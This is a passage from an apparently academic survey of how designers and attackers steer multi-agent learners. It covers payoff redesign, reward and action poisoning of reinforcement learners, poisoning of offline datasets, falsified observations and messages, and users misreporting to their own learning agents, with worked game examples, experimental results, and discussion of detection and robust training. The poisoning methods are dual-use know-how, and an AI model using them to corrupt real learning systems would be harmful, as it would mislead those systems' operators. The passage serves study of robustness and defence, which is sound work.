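The pasture game resembles the Cournot duopoly. Two farmers can each graze up to 15 sheep, and the price of a sheep falls as the total rises. At the equilibrium each grazes 12, but they would earn more in total if each grazed 10. With 16 actions each, the farmers have a lot to try out, and they missed the target outcome in most of the first 10,000 rounds.

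Rock-paper-scissors was the hardest case because the target makes one player lose every round. A loss is the worst result the game allows, so the designer cannot penalize that player more heavily for leaving the target. Ma and colleagues solve this by changing the game over time. At first, rock against paper counts as a tie, and the row player gets a worse result for any other choice. The designer then gradually worsens all of the row player's results until it loses whatever either player does. In the run shown above, the advantage of playing rock shrinks like $t^{-0.2}$, slowly enough that the total advantage still grows faster than regret. The best guarantee for total cost in such cases is of order $T^{3/4}$.

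Scores between a win and a loss would look suspicious in this game, so Ma and colleagues also tested a version that reports only wins and losses, drawn at random with the right average. It did almost as well: after 10 million rounds, 88% were on target.

### Choosing payoffs from a short list

In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) require every new payoff to come from a fixed list, such as the grades A to F. They assume that the players find an equilibrium, without modeling how the players learn.

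In a two-player zero-sum game, the list needs at least three values. If the table shows the row player's payoffs, the target entry must be higher than the others in its column, or the row player would switch actions, and lower than the others in its row, or the column player would switch. That takes a low, a middle and a high value, and Han and colleagues show that three are always enough. In games that needn't be zero-sum, two values are enough because the designer can give each player the high value for its target action and the low value for any other.

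Han and colleagues give a zero-sum example in which the permitted values are −1, 0, 1 and 2. Take the top left entry as the target:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original table, the row player is indifferent between the two entries in the left column. Both changes remove the tie and make the top left entry the only equilibrium. Han and colleagues measure cost by adding up the changes across the whole table, so each change has a cost of 1.

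But the two would not cost the same to run. The first changes the payoff of the target itself, so the designer has to transfer 1 from the column player to the row player in every round. The second only threatens the row player with a loss if it moves down. Edits of the same size can also differ in running cost in the prisoner's dilemma. With whole-number payoffs from 0 to 5, making cooperation strictly dominant takes changes of at least 10 in total, which is what the design above uses. The designer could also raise mutual cooperation to 5 each, lower the lone defector's payoff to 4 and give the lone cooperator 2. This also takes changes of 10, but it costs 4 in every round of mutual cooperation. Someone who wants to run the game for a long time should therefore count the changes to the cells that the players will use, as Ma and colleagues do, rather than the changes to the whole table.

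The short list of allowed payoffs also restricts the payoff at the target outcome. If a zero-sum game has only wins, ties and losses, the target must be a tie to be a strict equilibrium. A fixed payoff table therefore can't make the row player lose every round at such an equilibrium, which is why Ma and colleagues needed random results that change over time.

The smallest edit is easy to find. The designer fixes a value for the target entry, leaves unchanged every permitted entry that already satisfies the inequalities, and moves each of the others to the nearest permitted value that does. It repeats this for each possible value of the target entry and keeps the smallest edit. In tests on random games with six actions per player and ten permitted values, the target outcome was the only equilibrium every time.

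### When the designer doesn't know the payoffs

All these designs start from a known payoff table. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain why a designer without one can't find out what an action is worth to a learner by raising the payment for it until the learner switches. A learner's choices depend on past payments as well as current ones, and a learner that has done better than any fixed action would have has negative regret. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and its regret is −1,000, it can do anything for the next 1,000 rounds and still have low regret, so the designer learns nothing from its choices in those rounds.

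The designer can learn how a player's rewards differ between actions by setting up a contest with the player. The designer adjusts payments to minimize the player's total reward, while the player tries to maximize it. The contest balances when the payments cancel the differences in reward between the player's actions. For a hunter whose partner always hunts hare, the average payment for stag would settle 3 above the average payment for hare, showing that hunting stag is worth 3 less without the payments. With several players, the designer uses signals to keep its experiments on each player separate. Halving the error in the estimates takes four times as many rounds.

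Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study a designer who sees only the players' moves. The designer learns the payoffs, works out which equilibrium with advice best serves its own goals, and steers the players there. In games with a single move per player, their bound on the learning time grows in proportion to the number of cells in the payoff table, whereas the earlier bound grows with at least the fifth power of that number. Up to logarithmic factors, the players' distance from following the advice and the designer's shortfall from its best result both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$. The average payment shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$.

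That is extremely slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average payment to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds, and reducing it to 0.01 takes $10^{16}$. These are upper bounds, so actual payments may fall faster, but in this form the result mainly shows that steering is possible without knowing the payoffs.

### What the designer needs from the players

| Work | May the designer deduct? | Target | Cost | Assumption about players |
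|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monderer and Tennenholtz | No | Any outcome | Sum of deviation gains, zero for equilibria | Avoid dominated actions |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | Any outcome | Order $\sqrt{T}$, or $T^{3/4}$ at the edge of the range | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | No | Equilibria, with advice if mixed | Order $T^{3/4}$ for single-move games | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ |
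| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | No | Best outcome after payments | May grow in proportion to $T$ | Low regret for each signal |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | No | Best equilibrium with advice | Order $T^{7/8}$, up to logarithms | Low regret in each context |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Any outcome | Total edit to the table | Play an equilibrium |

Low regret for each signal or context is a stronger condition than low regret overall. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that a player keeps a separate memory for every label the designer attaches to a round, and resumes learning from that memory when the label appears again. Software can work this way if its owner agrees. A learner that ignores the labels would carry what it learned in one experiment into the next.

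The designer's savings disappear if the learners do not have low regret. Suppose each hunter in the stag hunt never stops experimenting and chooses at random in a tenth of all rounds. Each then hunts hare 5% of the time, and the promise of 4 costs the designer an average of 0.38 per round indefinitely. A player who defects whatever it earns is worse for the designer. In the prisoner's dilemma with deductions, such a player, facing one who has learned to cooperate, makes the designer change payoffs by 5 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the changes total 50,000, instead of at most 500.

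Players can also have high regret because they plan ahead. If the designer in the stag hunt promised a lone stag hunter 6 instead of 4, two hunters could take turns hunting stag alone while the other takes a hare. They would average 4.5 each, more than the 4 they get from hunting stag together. The designer would pay 6 in every round. Each hunter's regret would grow by an average of half a unit per round, because every other round it would take a hare for 3 when stag would have paid 4. A no-regret learner wouldn't keep this up, although it makes both hunters better off. With any promise between 3 and 5, taking turns earns them less than hunting stag together.

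## Tampering with actions and rewards in games with states

The hunters and prisoners in the previous section faced the same payoff table in every round. Often, though, agents' actions in one round change the situation they face in the next, and so does outside interference.

A Markov game adds a state, such as the level of a lake or the charge in a robot's battery. In state $s$, the players choose a joint action $a$. Each player $i$ receives a reward $u_i(s,a)$, and the game moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy now assigns an action to each state. If everyone follows a given policy from the next step on, the joint action $a$ is worth

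$$Q_i(s,a) = u_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s')$$

to player $i$, where $V_i(s')$ is the total reward it can then expect from state $s'$. Reward poisoning changes only the first term directly, while action poisoning changes both.

Consider two boats that fish the same lake. In spring, each boat catches 0.3 by fishing lightly or 0.5 by fishing heavily. If both fish heavily, the lake is full in autumn with probability 0.1, and otherwise with probability 0.9. Each boat then catches 0.9 from a full lake or 0.1 from a depleted one, with no further choice to make. The next year starts afresh. A boat's expected catch for the year is:

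| | Other fishes lightly | Other fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Fishes lightly** | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| **Fishes heavily** | 1.32 | 0.68 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, exactly one boat fishes heavily. Suppose an attacker wants both to do so.

### Why one kind of tampering may not be enough

In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai study an attacker who sits between the agents and their environment, replacing actions and changing rewards to make the agents follow a target policy. The total tampering is the number of actions replaced plus the sizes of all the reward changes. An attack is successful if the agents depart from the target policy in only a sublinear number of steps. It is also efficient if the total tampering is sublinear, which requires the attacker to almost always leave the agents alone when they follow the target policy.

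Under that restriction, replacing actions can't make both boats fish heavily. The attacker can give a boat that fishes lightly the result of another joint action, but the worst result in the table is 0.68, which each boat gets when both fish heavily. Light fishing can therefore look as bad as heavy fishing but no worse, so a no-regret learner has no reason to prefer heavy fishing.

Liu and Lai prove the general point with a one-state game. Two agents each get 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect, and the attacker wants both to defect. To make mutual defection look better than 0.1 by a margin $\varepsilon$, the attacker must replace actions in at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the rounds in which both defect. The number of actions it replaces then grows in proportion to $T$.

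Reward poisoning would work in that one-state game, because the attacker could report 0 to anyone who cooperated. On the lake, reporting 0 isn't enough. Suppose one boat fishes heavily and the attacker reports a spring catch of 0 whenever the other fishes lightly. The other boat still expects a total of 0.82 from fishing lightly, all of it in autumn, compared with 0.68 from fishing heavily.

The attacker could also make a full lake look less valuable. But the lake is sometimes full even when both boats fish heavily, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying those catches indefinitely. Understating the catch from a full lake by 0.175 closes the gap of 0.14 with the least falsification. A full lake occurs in a tenth of the years in which both boats fish heavily, so the falsification averages only 0.0175 per boat per year.

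If two heavy catches always emptied the lake, the attack would succeed at sublinear cost, because the attacker could report a catch of 0 from every full lake and would rarely have to do so once both boats fished heavily. The attack would also succeed if the attacker could report a spring catch of −0.2, because light fishing would then appear to yield only 0.62 over the year. But no boat can catch a negative amount of fish, and Liu and Lai's impossibility result for reward poisoning likewise excludes average rewards outside the normal range. Their three-state example has the same structure as the lake, in that the target policy leads mostly to a poor state and occasionally to a good one.

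Their impossibility results cover only attackers whose changes depend on the current state and actions. An attacker with memory could report an empty autumn catch only in years when someone had fished lightly in spring. This could work on boats that compare whole-year totals. It would work less well on boats that learn the value of a full lake separately, as many reinforcement learning methods do, because they would mostly see full lakes in years when both had fished heavily and the catch was reported accurately.

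Tampering with only actions or only rewards is enough for some targets. Liu and Lai show that replacing actions can work if every state has a joint action that is worse for all the agents than the target, which the attacker can use as a threat. They show that changing rewards can work if the target's reward at each step exceeds the number of steps left multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest average rewards. In a game of six steps with rewards between 0 and 1, this requires a gap below 0.2. They acknowledge that both conditions may be too strict to hold in practice.

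### What the combination achieves

An attacker who controls both actions and rewards can remove both the immediate reward and the future benefit of an action it doesn't want. In Liu and Lai's mixed attack, when an agent deviates from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and sets its reward to 0. On the lake, a boat that tries to fish lightly fishes heavily instead and sees an empty net. Its choice no longer affects the autumn catch, and light fishing always looks 0.5 worse than heavy fishing.

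If each boat has a regret of 50 after 10,000 years, it has tried to fish lightly in at most 100 of those years. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 for changing the action and 0.5 for changing the reward, so the total for both boats is at most 300. Reward poisoning alone would cost at least 350 over the same period. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the totals after 10 million years are about 9,500 for the combined attack and 350,000 for reward poisoning alone.

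To use the mixed attack, the attacker must know the target policy, but not the rewards, the transition probabilities or the agents' algorithms. The target policy must give every agent a positive average reward in every state, because otherwise a reported reward of 0 wouldn't be a penalty. Every agent must also have sublinear regret. An attacker that has a goal but doesn't know which policy serves it can explore first. Liu and Lai prove that, against agents that use a method called V-learning, this attacker's cost and its shortfall from the best result are both of order $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the game, such as a year on the lake.

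One simulation ran the three-state game for 10 million episodes with V-learning agents. When the target was to defect in every state, the cost of the mixed attack grew sublinearly with time, while the costs of attacking only actions or only rewards grew linearly. For an easier target, all three costs grew sublinearly. In another simulation, with three can-collecting robots, an attacker that first had to find its target policy did nearly as well as one given the policy at the start.

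The attacker's low cost partly reflects how Liu and Lai measure it. They count replacing an action the same as changing a reward by 1, but on the lake, replacing an action means taking control of a boat, which is a much deeper intrusion than falsifying a catch report. An attacker with that much control could also make both boats fish heavily every year without teaching them anything, but if they learn to do so, it rarely has to intervene later.

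### Testing whether a target can be reached

Liu and Lai's conditions are sufficient, so a target that violates them may still be reachable. For a single learner, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for reward poisoning. The test holds the rewards under the target policy fixed, since an efficient attacker can't keep changing them, and chooses the other rewards to make the target action look better than its alternatives by the widest possible margin. If that margin is positive, an attack can succeed against any no-regret learner with total tampering that grows sublinearly in $T$. Otherwise the environment is "intrinsically robust", and the tampering required grows in proportion to $T$ even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no special protection.

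The same reasoning applies to one boat if the other always fishes heavily. The attacker can freely change only the reward for light fishing. If rewards cannot be negative, the best margin is $0.68 - 0.82 = -0.14$, so the attack fails the test.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study environments where each reward is a weighted sum of features. This can add protection, because changing the reward for one action may also change it for others that share its features. They fitted such models to more complicated environments and found poisoning markedly harder in the environments that the test classed as robust. They caution that the test's guarantee applies only to the fitted model, not to the original environment.

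A designer who sets the rewards openly faces a similar problem. In *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask which policies a designer can turn into strict equilibria, where any player who deviates alone does worse. Their example is a government that changes tolls because it can't easily change the roads. A strict Nash equilibrium can't involve randomising, because players in equilibrium only randomise between actions that are equally good for them.

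Advice makes more outcomes possible. On the lake, a mediator could pick one boat at random each year and advise it to fish heavily and the other to fish lightly. The boat told to fish heavily expects 1.32 if it complies and 1.12 if it doesn't. The boat told to fish lightly expects 1.12 if it complies and 0.68 if it doesn't, so both strictly prefer to comply. McMahan and colleagues characterise exactly which behaviour a designer can enforce in this way in single-state games, and give sufficient conditions for games with states.

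They use linear programming to find the design with the lowest cost. The online cost weights each change by how often the target policy reaches it, while the offline cost totals the changes across the whole reward function. For two heavy-fishing boats, the design above has the lowest online cost, 0.0175 per boat, and an offline cost of 0.475 per boat. Raising the reward for heavy fishing from 0.5 to 0.94 would minimise the offline cost at 0.44 per boat, but the online cost would then be 0.44 per boat every year.

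*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, by McMahan, Wu and colleagues, addresses the related problem of finding the smallest change to a two-player zero-sum game that produces both a chosen equilibrium and a chosen range for one player's average winnings from the other.

### Poisoning recorded data

When agents learn only from a fixed set of records, an attacker can change the recorded rewards once, before training begins. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who aims to make each agent's target action strictly best in every state, whatever the other agents do. They measure the size of the attack as the sum of all changes to the recorded rewards.

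They use the following game to show why an attacker shouldn't treat each learner separately.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is better by 1 for each player, whatever the other player does. If the attacker wants both to play it, the attacker doesn't need to change anything, provided that the records cover every cell well. But an attacker using a method designed for single learners would ignore the other player's action and see only that action 1 gave a reward of 3 or 1, while action 2 gave 2 or 0.

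Suppose there are 100 records, with 10 in each cell where the players chose the same action and 40 in each of the other two. Action 1 then paid each player an average of 1.4, and action 2 paid 1.6. An attacker relying on these averages would change the rewards by at least 20 in total to reverse a ranking that did not need reversing. Whether the attacker can avoid this change depends on what the learners can see. Wu and colleagues assume that each learner's records include everyone's actions. Learners that saw only their own actions could make the same mistake as the attacker.

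How much an attacker must change the rewards depends heavily on which actions the records contain. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose the attacker wants cooperation to look better by 1 in every case. If 1,000 records are spread evenly over the four cells, the changes must total 2,500. If 970 of them show mutual defection and 10 fall in each other cell, the changes need to total only 100, because a small total change is enough to shift the average in a cell with few records.

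Cautious learners force the attacker to change the rewards more. Because an average over 10 records is unreliable, these learners consider a range of games that could have produced the data, and the attacker must make the target action best in all of them. Wu and colleagues show that the attacker can find the smallest changes that work by linear programming. They also prove that the attacker can't steer some learners to the target action if even one joint action is missing from the records for any state, because it can't falsify a reward that was never recorded.

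In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) drop this requirement for two-player zero-sum games. The attacker only has to make the target the unique Nash equilibrium. In a single-state game, this depends only on the outcomes where at most one player deviates from the target, which are 19 of the 100 outcomes when each player has ten actions.

Uniqueness matters because learners may pick the wrong equilibrium when there are several. In a zero-sum game, any strict pure equilibrium is unique, but other games can have more than one. The stag hunt has two, so data that made hare hunting a strict equilibrium wouldn't guarantee that anyone learned to hunt hare.

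Wu and colleagues describe the attack geometrically, using two sets of games. The first contains all the games in which the target is the only equilibrium, and the second contains all the games that the learners might consider plausible given the data. The attack succeeds if the second set lies inside the first. Suppose the row player's average reward is 0.5 at the target and 0.4 for the alternative, with an uncertainty of 0.1 either way. The true rewards could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.5. These ranges overlap, so the attacker must widen the gap to more than 0.2, even though the target already looks better. If the alternative has 25 records, the attacker can do this by lowering the reward in each by slightly more than 0.1, a total change of slightly more than 2.5. Because linear inequalities can describe both sets, or close approximations to them, linear programming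 again finds an attack that keeps the total change small.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) develops defences for agents that learn from records of people's preferences, rather than numerical rewards, when an attacker has corrupted a fraction of the data.

### Guarantees and detection

| | Attack during learning | Attack on recorded data |
|---|---|---|
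| **What the attacker changes** | Actions, rewards or both | Stored rewards |
| **Access needed** | Throughout learning | Once, before training |
| **What determines the cost** | How often learners leave the target | How many records need changing, and by how much |
| **What a successful attack guarantees** | The target in all but a sublinear number of steps | The target as the dominant or only equilibrium in every plausible game |
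| **What could expose it** | Comparing chosen actions with executed ones, or rewards with independent measurements | Comparing the records with an untouched copy, or trying other actions in the real game |

Checking for unusual values can help in both cases, but falsified payoffs are hard to detect if they all come from the normal set of values, as Han and colleagues point out for one-shot games.

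Replaced actions should be easier to notice than false rewards, at least for agents that can observe which actions are carried out. A crew that meant to fish lightly but finds its nets overflowing has evidence of tampering, regardless of the catch someone reports. Liu and Lai's agents lack this evidence because they see only the reward and the next state.

An attack on recorded data can go unnoticed as long as the agents follow the policy they learned. In the poisoned prisoner's dilemma, the attacker leaves the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation unchanged, so agents who cooperate get exactly what the data led them to expect. Agents that keep learning after training are harder to fool. In the dataset with 10 records of a lone defector, the attacker lowers the defector's payoff from 5 to 2. Six accurate observations raise the average above 3, which makes defecting against a cooperator look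 better again. With evenly spread records, this would take 126 observations, so the attack lasts about 20 times as long but requires 25 times as much total change to the recorded payoffs.

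## False observations and messages

The agents in the previous section always knew which state they were in. Someone can also falsify what agents observe or the messages they send one another. The result depends on whether the agents are still learning.

The two hunters hunt stag if they see their partner's signal fire and hare if they don't. Suppose both fires burn before every hunt, but a saboteur hides each hunter's fire from the other with probability $q$, independently. If the hunters never change their rule, each earns $4(1-q)^2 + 3q$ on average, which is 3.54 for $q = 0.1$ and 2.64 for $q = 0.4$. When the saboteur leaves, each earns 4 again.

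Hunters who are still learning will change their rule. A partner who follows the old rule hunts stag with probability $1-q$, so hunting stag yields $4(1-q)$ on average and hunting hare yields 3, whether or not a hunter sees the fire. At $q = 0.1$, stag yields 3.6, so the hunters learn to ignore missing fires, hunt stag every time and earn 4. At $q = 0.4$, stag yields 2.4, so they learn to hunt hare every time. They keep hunting hare after the saboteur leaves, because it is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare.

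Sabotage during training can therefore change which equilibrium the agents reach, whereas after training it changes only how they play. Researchers have mostly studied attacks that don't falsify observations during training. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares eight earlier attacks on cooperative agents. Four of them interfere with training, and only one of those four, by Zheng and colleagues (2023), falsifies observations.

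### When agents can't trust what they see

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) gives every agent its own adversary. The adversary knows the true state and can show its agent any state from a permitted set. The agent chooses an action based on what it sees, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. All agents share one reward, which the adversaries try to minimise.

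In their example, two robots each choose between two actions. In state A they earn 1 if they choose the same action, and in state B they earn 1 if they choose different ones. Choosing the same action moves them to the other state, and choosing different actions keeps them in the same state. Each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, so earning 1 in every round is worth 100.

With accurate observations, the robots should take the same action in state A and different actions in state B, which is worth 100 from either state. If the adversaries always show them the wrong state, this rule earns nothing. If the robots knew that the adversaries always did this, they could reverse the rule, but then the adversaries would show them the true state. Standard models of imperfect information assume fixed error rates, so they don't cover adversaries that respond to the robots' rule.

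The table shows what some rules are worth against the worst adversaries.

| Robots' rule | Starting in A | Starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| Match in A, differ in B | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Each tosses a coin | 50 | 50 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |

No policy does best from every state, so an optimal policy in the usual sense doesn't exist. To guarantee 100 from B, the robots must choose different actions there whatever the adversaries show them. The adversaries can show them the same things in A, so the robots will choose different actions there too and earn nothing from A.

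### Does an equilibrium exist?

Han and colleagues next consider a robust Nash equilibrium, in which, from every state, no agent can earn more and no adversary can do more harm by changing its policy alone. They prove that such an equilibrium need not exist, using a variant of the robot game in which matching in A keeps the robots in A and differing moves them to B. Always matching is now worth 100 from A and 99 from B, and always differing is worth 99 from A and 100 from B. They argue that an equilibrium would require the robots to match in A and differ in B, which the robots can't do reliably when they don't know the state.

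That argument seems to leave out the case where the robots choose by tossing coins. If one robot tosses a coin in every round, the other matches it half the time whatever it does. So when both toss coins, neither can gain by changing alone, and the adversaries can't affect anything. This satisfies the definition of a robust equilibrium, but it is a poor one, worth only 50, like the equilibrium in which two hunters both chase hare.

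The theorem is still true, because a simpler game has no robust equilibrium. Every morning a driver chooses between two bridges, only one of which ever opens, and earns 1 for choosing that one. A sign shows which it is, but an adversary can change the sign. The driver's policy can depend only on today's sign. In equilibrium, the driver must earn 1 every morning if the left bridge is the open one, since otherwise the driver would gain by always going left. The same is true for the right bridge. The driver can choose correctly in both cases only if the sign differs between them and the driver acts on it. But then the adversary would gain by swapping the signs.

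He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, reach a more positive conclusion. They define equilibrium in essentially the same way, and state that one always exists, possibly with randomised policies, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the rules of the game don't change over time.
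- In every state, each of an adversary's actions produces a different false observation, and every possible observation can be produced (the perturbation function is a bijection).
- All agents share one reward function.

The shared reward lets them treat all the agents as one player and all the adversaries as its opponent in a zero-sum game. They take the bijection to mean that an adversary that doesn't randomise only permutes the states. Han and colleagues show that if such a permutation is fixed, the agents face an ordinary Markov game with relabelled states. They single out this condition when contrasting the two results.

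But the condition doesn't seem to be enough. The driver's adversary has two actions, leaving the sign alone or swapping it. Each action produces a different sign and there is only one reward, so the game meets all the conditions, but it still has no equilibrium. The driver could undo a swap it knew about, but the adversary chooses whether to swap.

The two papers differ over whether an agent can combine solutions found separately for each state. If we consider only mornings when the left bridge is open, "always go left" solves the driver's problem, and if we consider only mornings when the right bridge is open, "always go right" does. The equation that He and colleagues use to define the value of the game picks the best policy separately for each true state in this way. Han and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists for each state taken alone, but point out that an agent who can't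 tell the states apart can't switch between these solutions.

An agent that sees the true state can adjust its action to that state, even if it is unsure about the rewards or how the state will change. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) analyzes a fishing protection game in which one parameter may differ from its expected value by up to 0.005. Both agents know the state, and in the last round the game has a unique robust equilibrium in every state.

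One way to avoid the conflict between states is to average over them. Han and colleagues define a robust agent policy as one that maximises the worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states, and prove that one always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. In the first robot game, always differing is best if play always starts in B. If play is equally likely to start in A or B, the best possible average is 50. The adversaries can prevent the robots from averaging more than 50 by showing them the same state every time, and the robots can guarantee 50 with any rule that ignores what they see.

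He et al. object that maximising the worst-case reward makes sense for a team but not for agents with different interests, who also have to respond to one another. This is a good reason to look for an equilibrium, but their proof that one exists covers only agents who share a reward.

The policies in these theorems can't use past rewards, so neither result describes what learners will do. A driver that remembered its rewards would find the open bridge within two mornings, whatever the sign showed. He and colleagues do extend their result to policies that use a limited number of past observations.

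### Training under attack

Han and colleagues also ran experiments in which observations were false during both training and testing. Their method, RMA3C, trains every agent together with an adversary that learns to mislead it. The researchers then saved these adversaries and used them against agents trained with standard methods, including MADDPG, in four simulated tasks where agents move around landmarks. The adversaries could change each coordinate of an observation by at most 1. The table shows the average reward per episode (higher is better) in tests of 2,000 episodes, repeated ten times.

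| Task | MADDPG, accurate observations | MADDPG, random errors | MADDPG, trained adversary | RMA3C, trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all landmarks | −388.6 | −487.7 | −537.6 | −400.8 |
| Guide a partner to its target | −45.8 | −55.8 | −71.7 | −50.2 |
| Reach a landmark despite an opponent | −8.8 | −11.2 | −14.7 | −9.6 |
| Hide the target from an opponent | 3.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |

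In the first task, random errors made the MADDPG agents' score about 25% worse, and the trained adversary made it 38% worse. The RMA3C agents did only 3% worse under attack than MADDPG agents did with accurate observations. The adversaries had learned to mislead RMA3C agents, so adversaries trained against MADDPG agents might worsen their score more.

An experiment like this could shift the learned equilibrium, but we can't tell from the scores whether it did. The agents were still under attack during the tests, so a low score could mean that they had learned a different policy, or that they had learned much the same policy but the false observations misled them. To separate these explanations, we would need to give the trained agents accurate observations and see whether they behave differently from agents trained without an attack.

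### Attacks on trained teams

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou froze the agents' policies before attacking. Their attacker can read the agents' observations and add small errors to them, but it cannot see the agents' actions, rewards or policies. It learns to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then chooses errors that make the predictions fail. The teammates then see conflicting versions of the same scene, such as a target in two different places. Data from 1,000 steps were enough to train the attacker, and using up to 100,000 steps brought no visible improvement. A second attack pushes the agents' observations in mutually perpendicular directions without reading anything.

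Experiments with both attacks covered 22 environments: ten in which agents collect food, six with warehouse robots and six StarCraft battles. The baselines were the most damaging of several kinds of random noise and an attacker with full access to the policies. Both attacks reduced team reward in the food and warehouse tasks. The blind attack often did at least as much harm as the other one when agents could see only part of their surroundings. In several StarCraft battles, though, it did little more harm than random noise.

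An attacker that can reach only some agents does more harm by choosing them well. Andam and colleagues used their prediction model to find the agents whose observations fitted together best, then applied the blind attack to them. Compared with attacking randomly chosen agents, this reduced the team's reward by an additional 11.5% of its normal level on average in the food tasks, and by about 6% in the other two groups. The largest additional loss was 58%.

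Attacks also made teams slower. The next table shows how much longer episodes became in the food tasks when the attacker could change each number in an observation by up to 0.25.

| Grid and field of view | Standard task | All agents must surround the food together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, whole grid | 76% | 189% |
| 10 × 10, whole grid | 29% | 42% |
| 8 × 8, two squares | 44% | 152% |
| 10 × 10, two squares | 21% | 69% |

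In all four pairs, the attack caused a longer delay when the task required all agents to cooperate. This fits the idea that conflicting observations cause harm by disrupting coordination.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, also attack trained agents, but choose a victim during the episode. Their attacker doesn't know the agents' policies, so it builds an imitation of the team and uses it to work out which false observation would make the victim take a particularly harmful action. According to Andam and colleagues, the attacker needs access to the agents' observations, actions and rewards, and to their environment. In eight environments, the attack did more damage than four existing attacks, and its changes were the hardest to detect.

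In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo study trained agents that send one another messages. Their attacker knows the victim's full policy and alters some of the messages that one agent receives. It picks its targets by estimating where a change would most affect the agent's choice. They measured total reward per episode in 30 scenarios, which covered navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks with two ways of communicating. Their attack was the most damaging in half of the scenarios, where it improved on the baseline attacks by an average of 42%. This figure compares the attacks with each other and is not the share of reward that the teams lost.

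### Lost reward and moved equilibria

In all three studies, the agents had stopped learning, so the attacks did not shift any equilibrium. Agents that kept learning might have adapted, as the hunters did at $q = 0.1$, or settled on something worse, as they did at $q = 0.4$.

Even when agents keep learning, lost reward is a poor measure of an equilibrium shift. For example, three robots that have to cover three landmarks can divide them up in six ways. An attack during training could make them settle on a different but equally good division, which would change the equilibrium without changing the reward.

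Some of the attacked teams in *Finding the Weakest Link* did better than the same teams without an attack. Standen, Kim and Szabo conclude that the agents were probably not as well trained as they had assumed. If a team shares a reward, and altering the messages to one agent changes only that agent's choices but raises the team's reward, then the agent wasn't playing its best reply, unless the improvement was due to chance. The team therefore wasn't at an equilibrium before the attack. An experiment on equilibrium shifts would first have to check that the undisturbed agents had reached an equilibrium. It could then train matched groups with and without false observations, compare their policies on accurate observations, and let both groups keep learning to see whether any difference lasts.

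## Disturbances caused by another player

The attackers in the previous sections all needed access to someone else's rewards, actions, observations or messages. A player can shift the equilibrium without such access, either by feeding false information to its own learner or by choosing moves that disrupt a rival's learning.

### Misinforming one's own learner

People often use learning agents that they didn't write. For example, an advertiser may enter a few figures on a website, whose software then learns how to bid in ad auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask what figures such users should enter. In their model, each user reports a figure to their agent once. The agents then play the game many times, and each learns to maximise the profit calculated from its user's report. The users' real profits still depend on the true figures. Choosing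 a report is therefore a move in a second game between the users, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game.

In the Cournot duopoly, suppose user 1 reports a cost of $40 - m$ and user 2 reports the true cost of 40. The agents settle at the equilibrium of the reported game:

$$x_1 = 30 + \tfrac{2}{3}m, \qquad x_2 = 30 - \tfrac{1}{3}m.$$

The price is then $30 - m/3$ above the true cost, so user 1's real profit is

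$$u_1 = \left(30 + \tfrac{2}{3}m\right)\left(30 - \tfrac{1}{3}m\right) = 900 + 10m - \tfrac{2}{9}m^2.$$

User 1's profit is largest at $m = 22.5$, when user 1 reports a cost of 17.5. The firms then make 45 and 22.5 units and earn 1,012.5 and 506.25, compared with 900 each if both users are honest. User 1 can gain from lying without finding the best report, because any reported cost of at least 0 but below 40 earns user 1 more than 900 if user 2 is honest.

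The gain comes entirely from the rival's reaction, as it did for the firm that underestimated its cost. If firm 2 stayed at 30 units, agent 1 would produce 41.25 units and its user would earn only about 773.

The agents can use any learning rule with low regret. Kolumbus and Nisan rely on a theorem by Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav, which shows that the average play of such learners in this game approaches the equilibrium. Play in a single round can differ from the equilibrium, but the users' average profits converge to their equilibrium values.

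### The advantage of moving first

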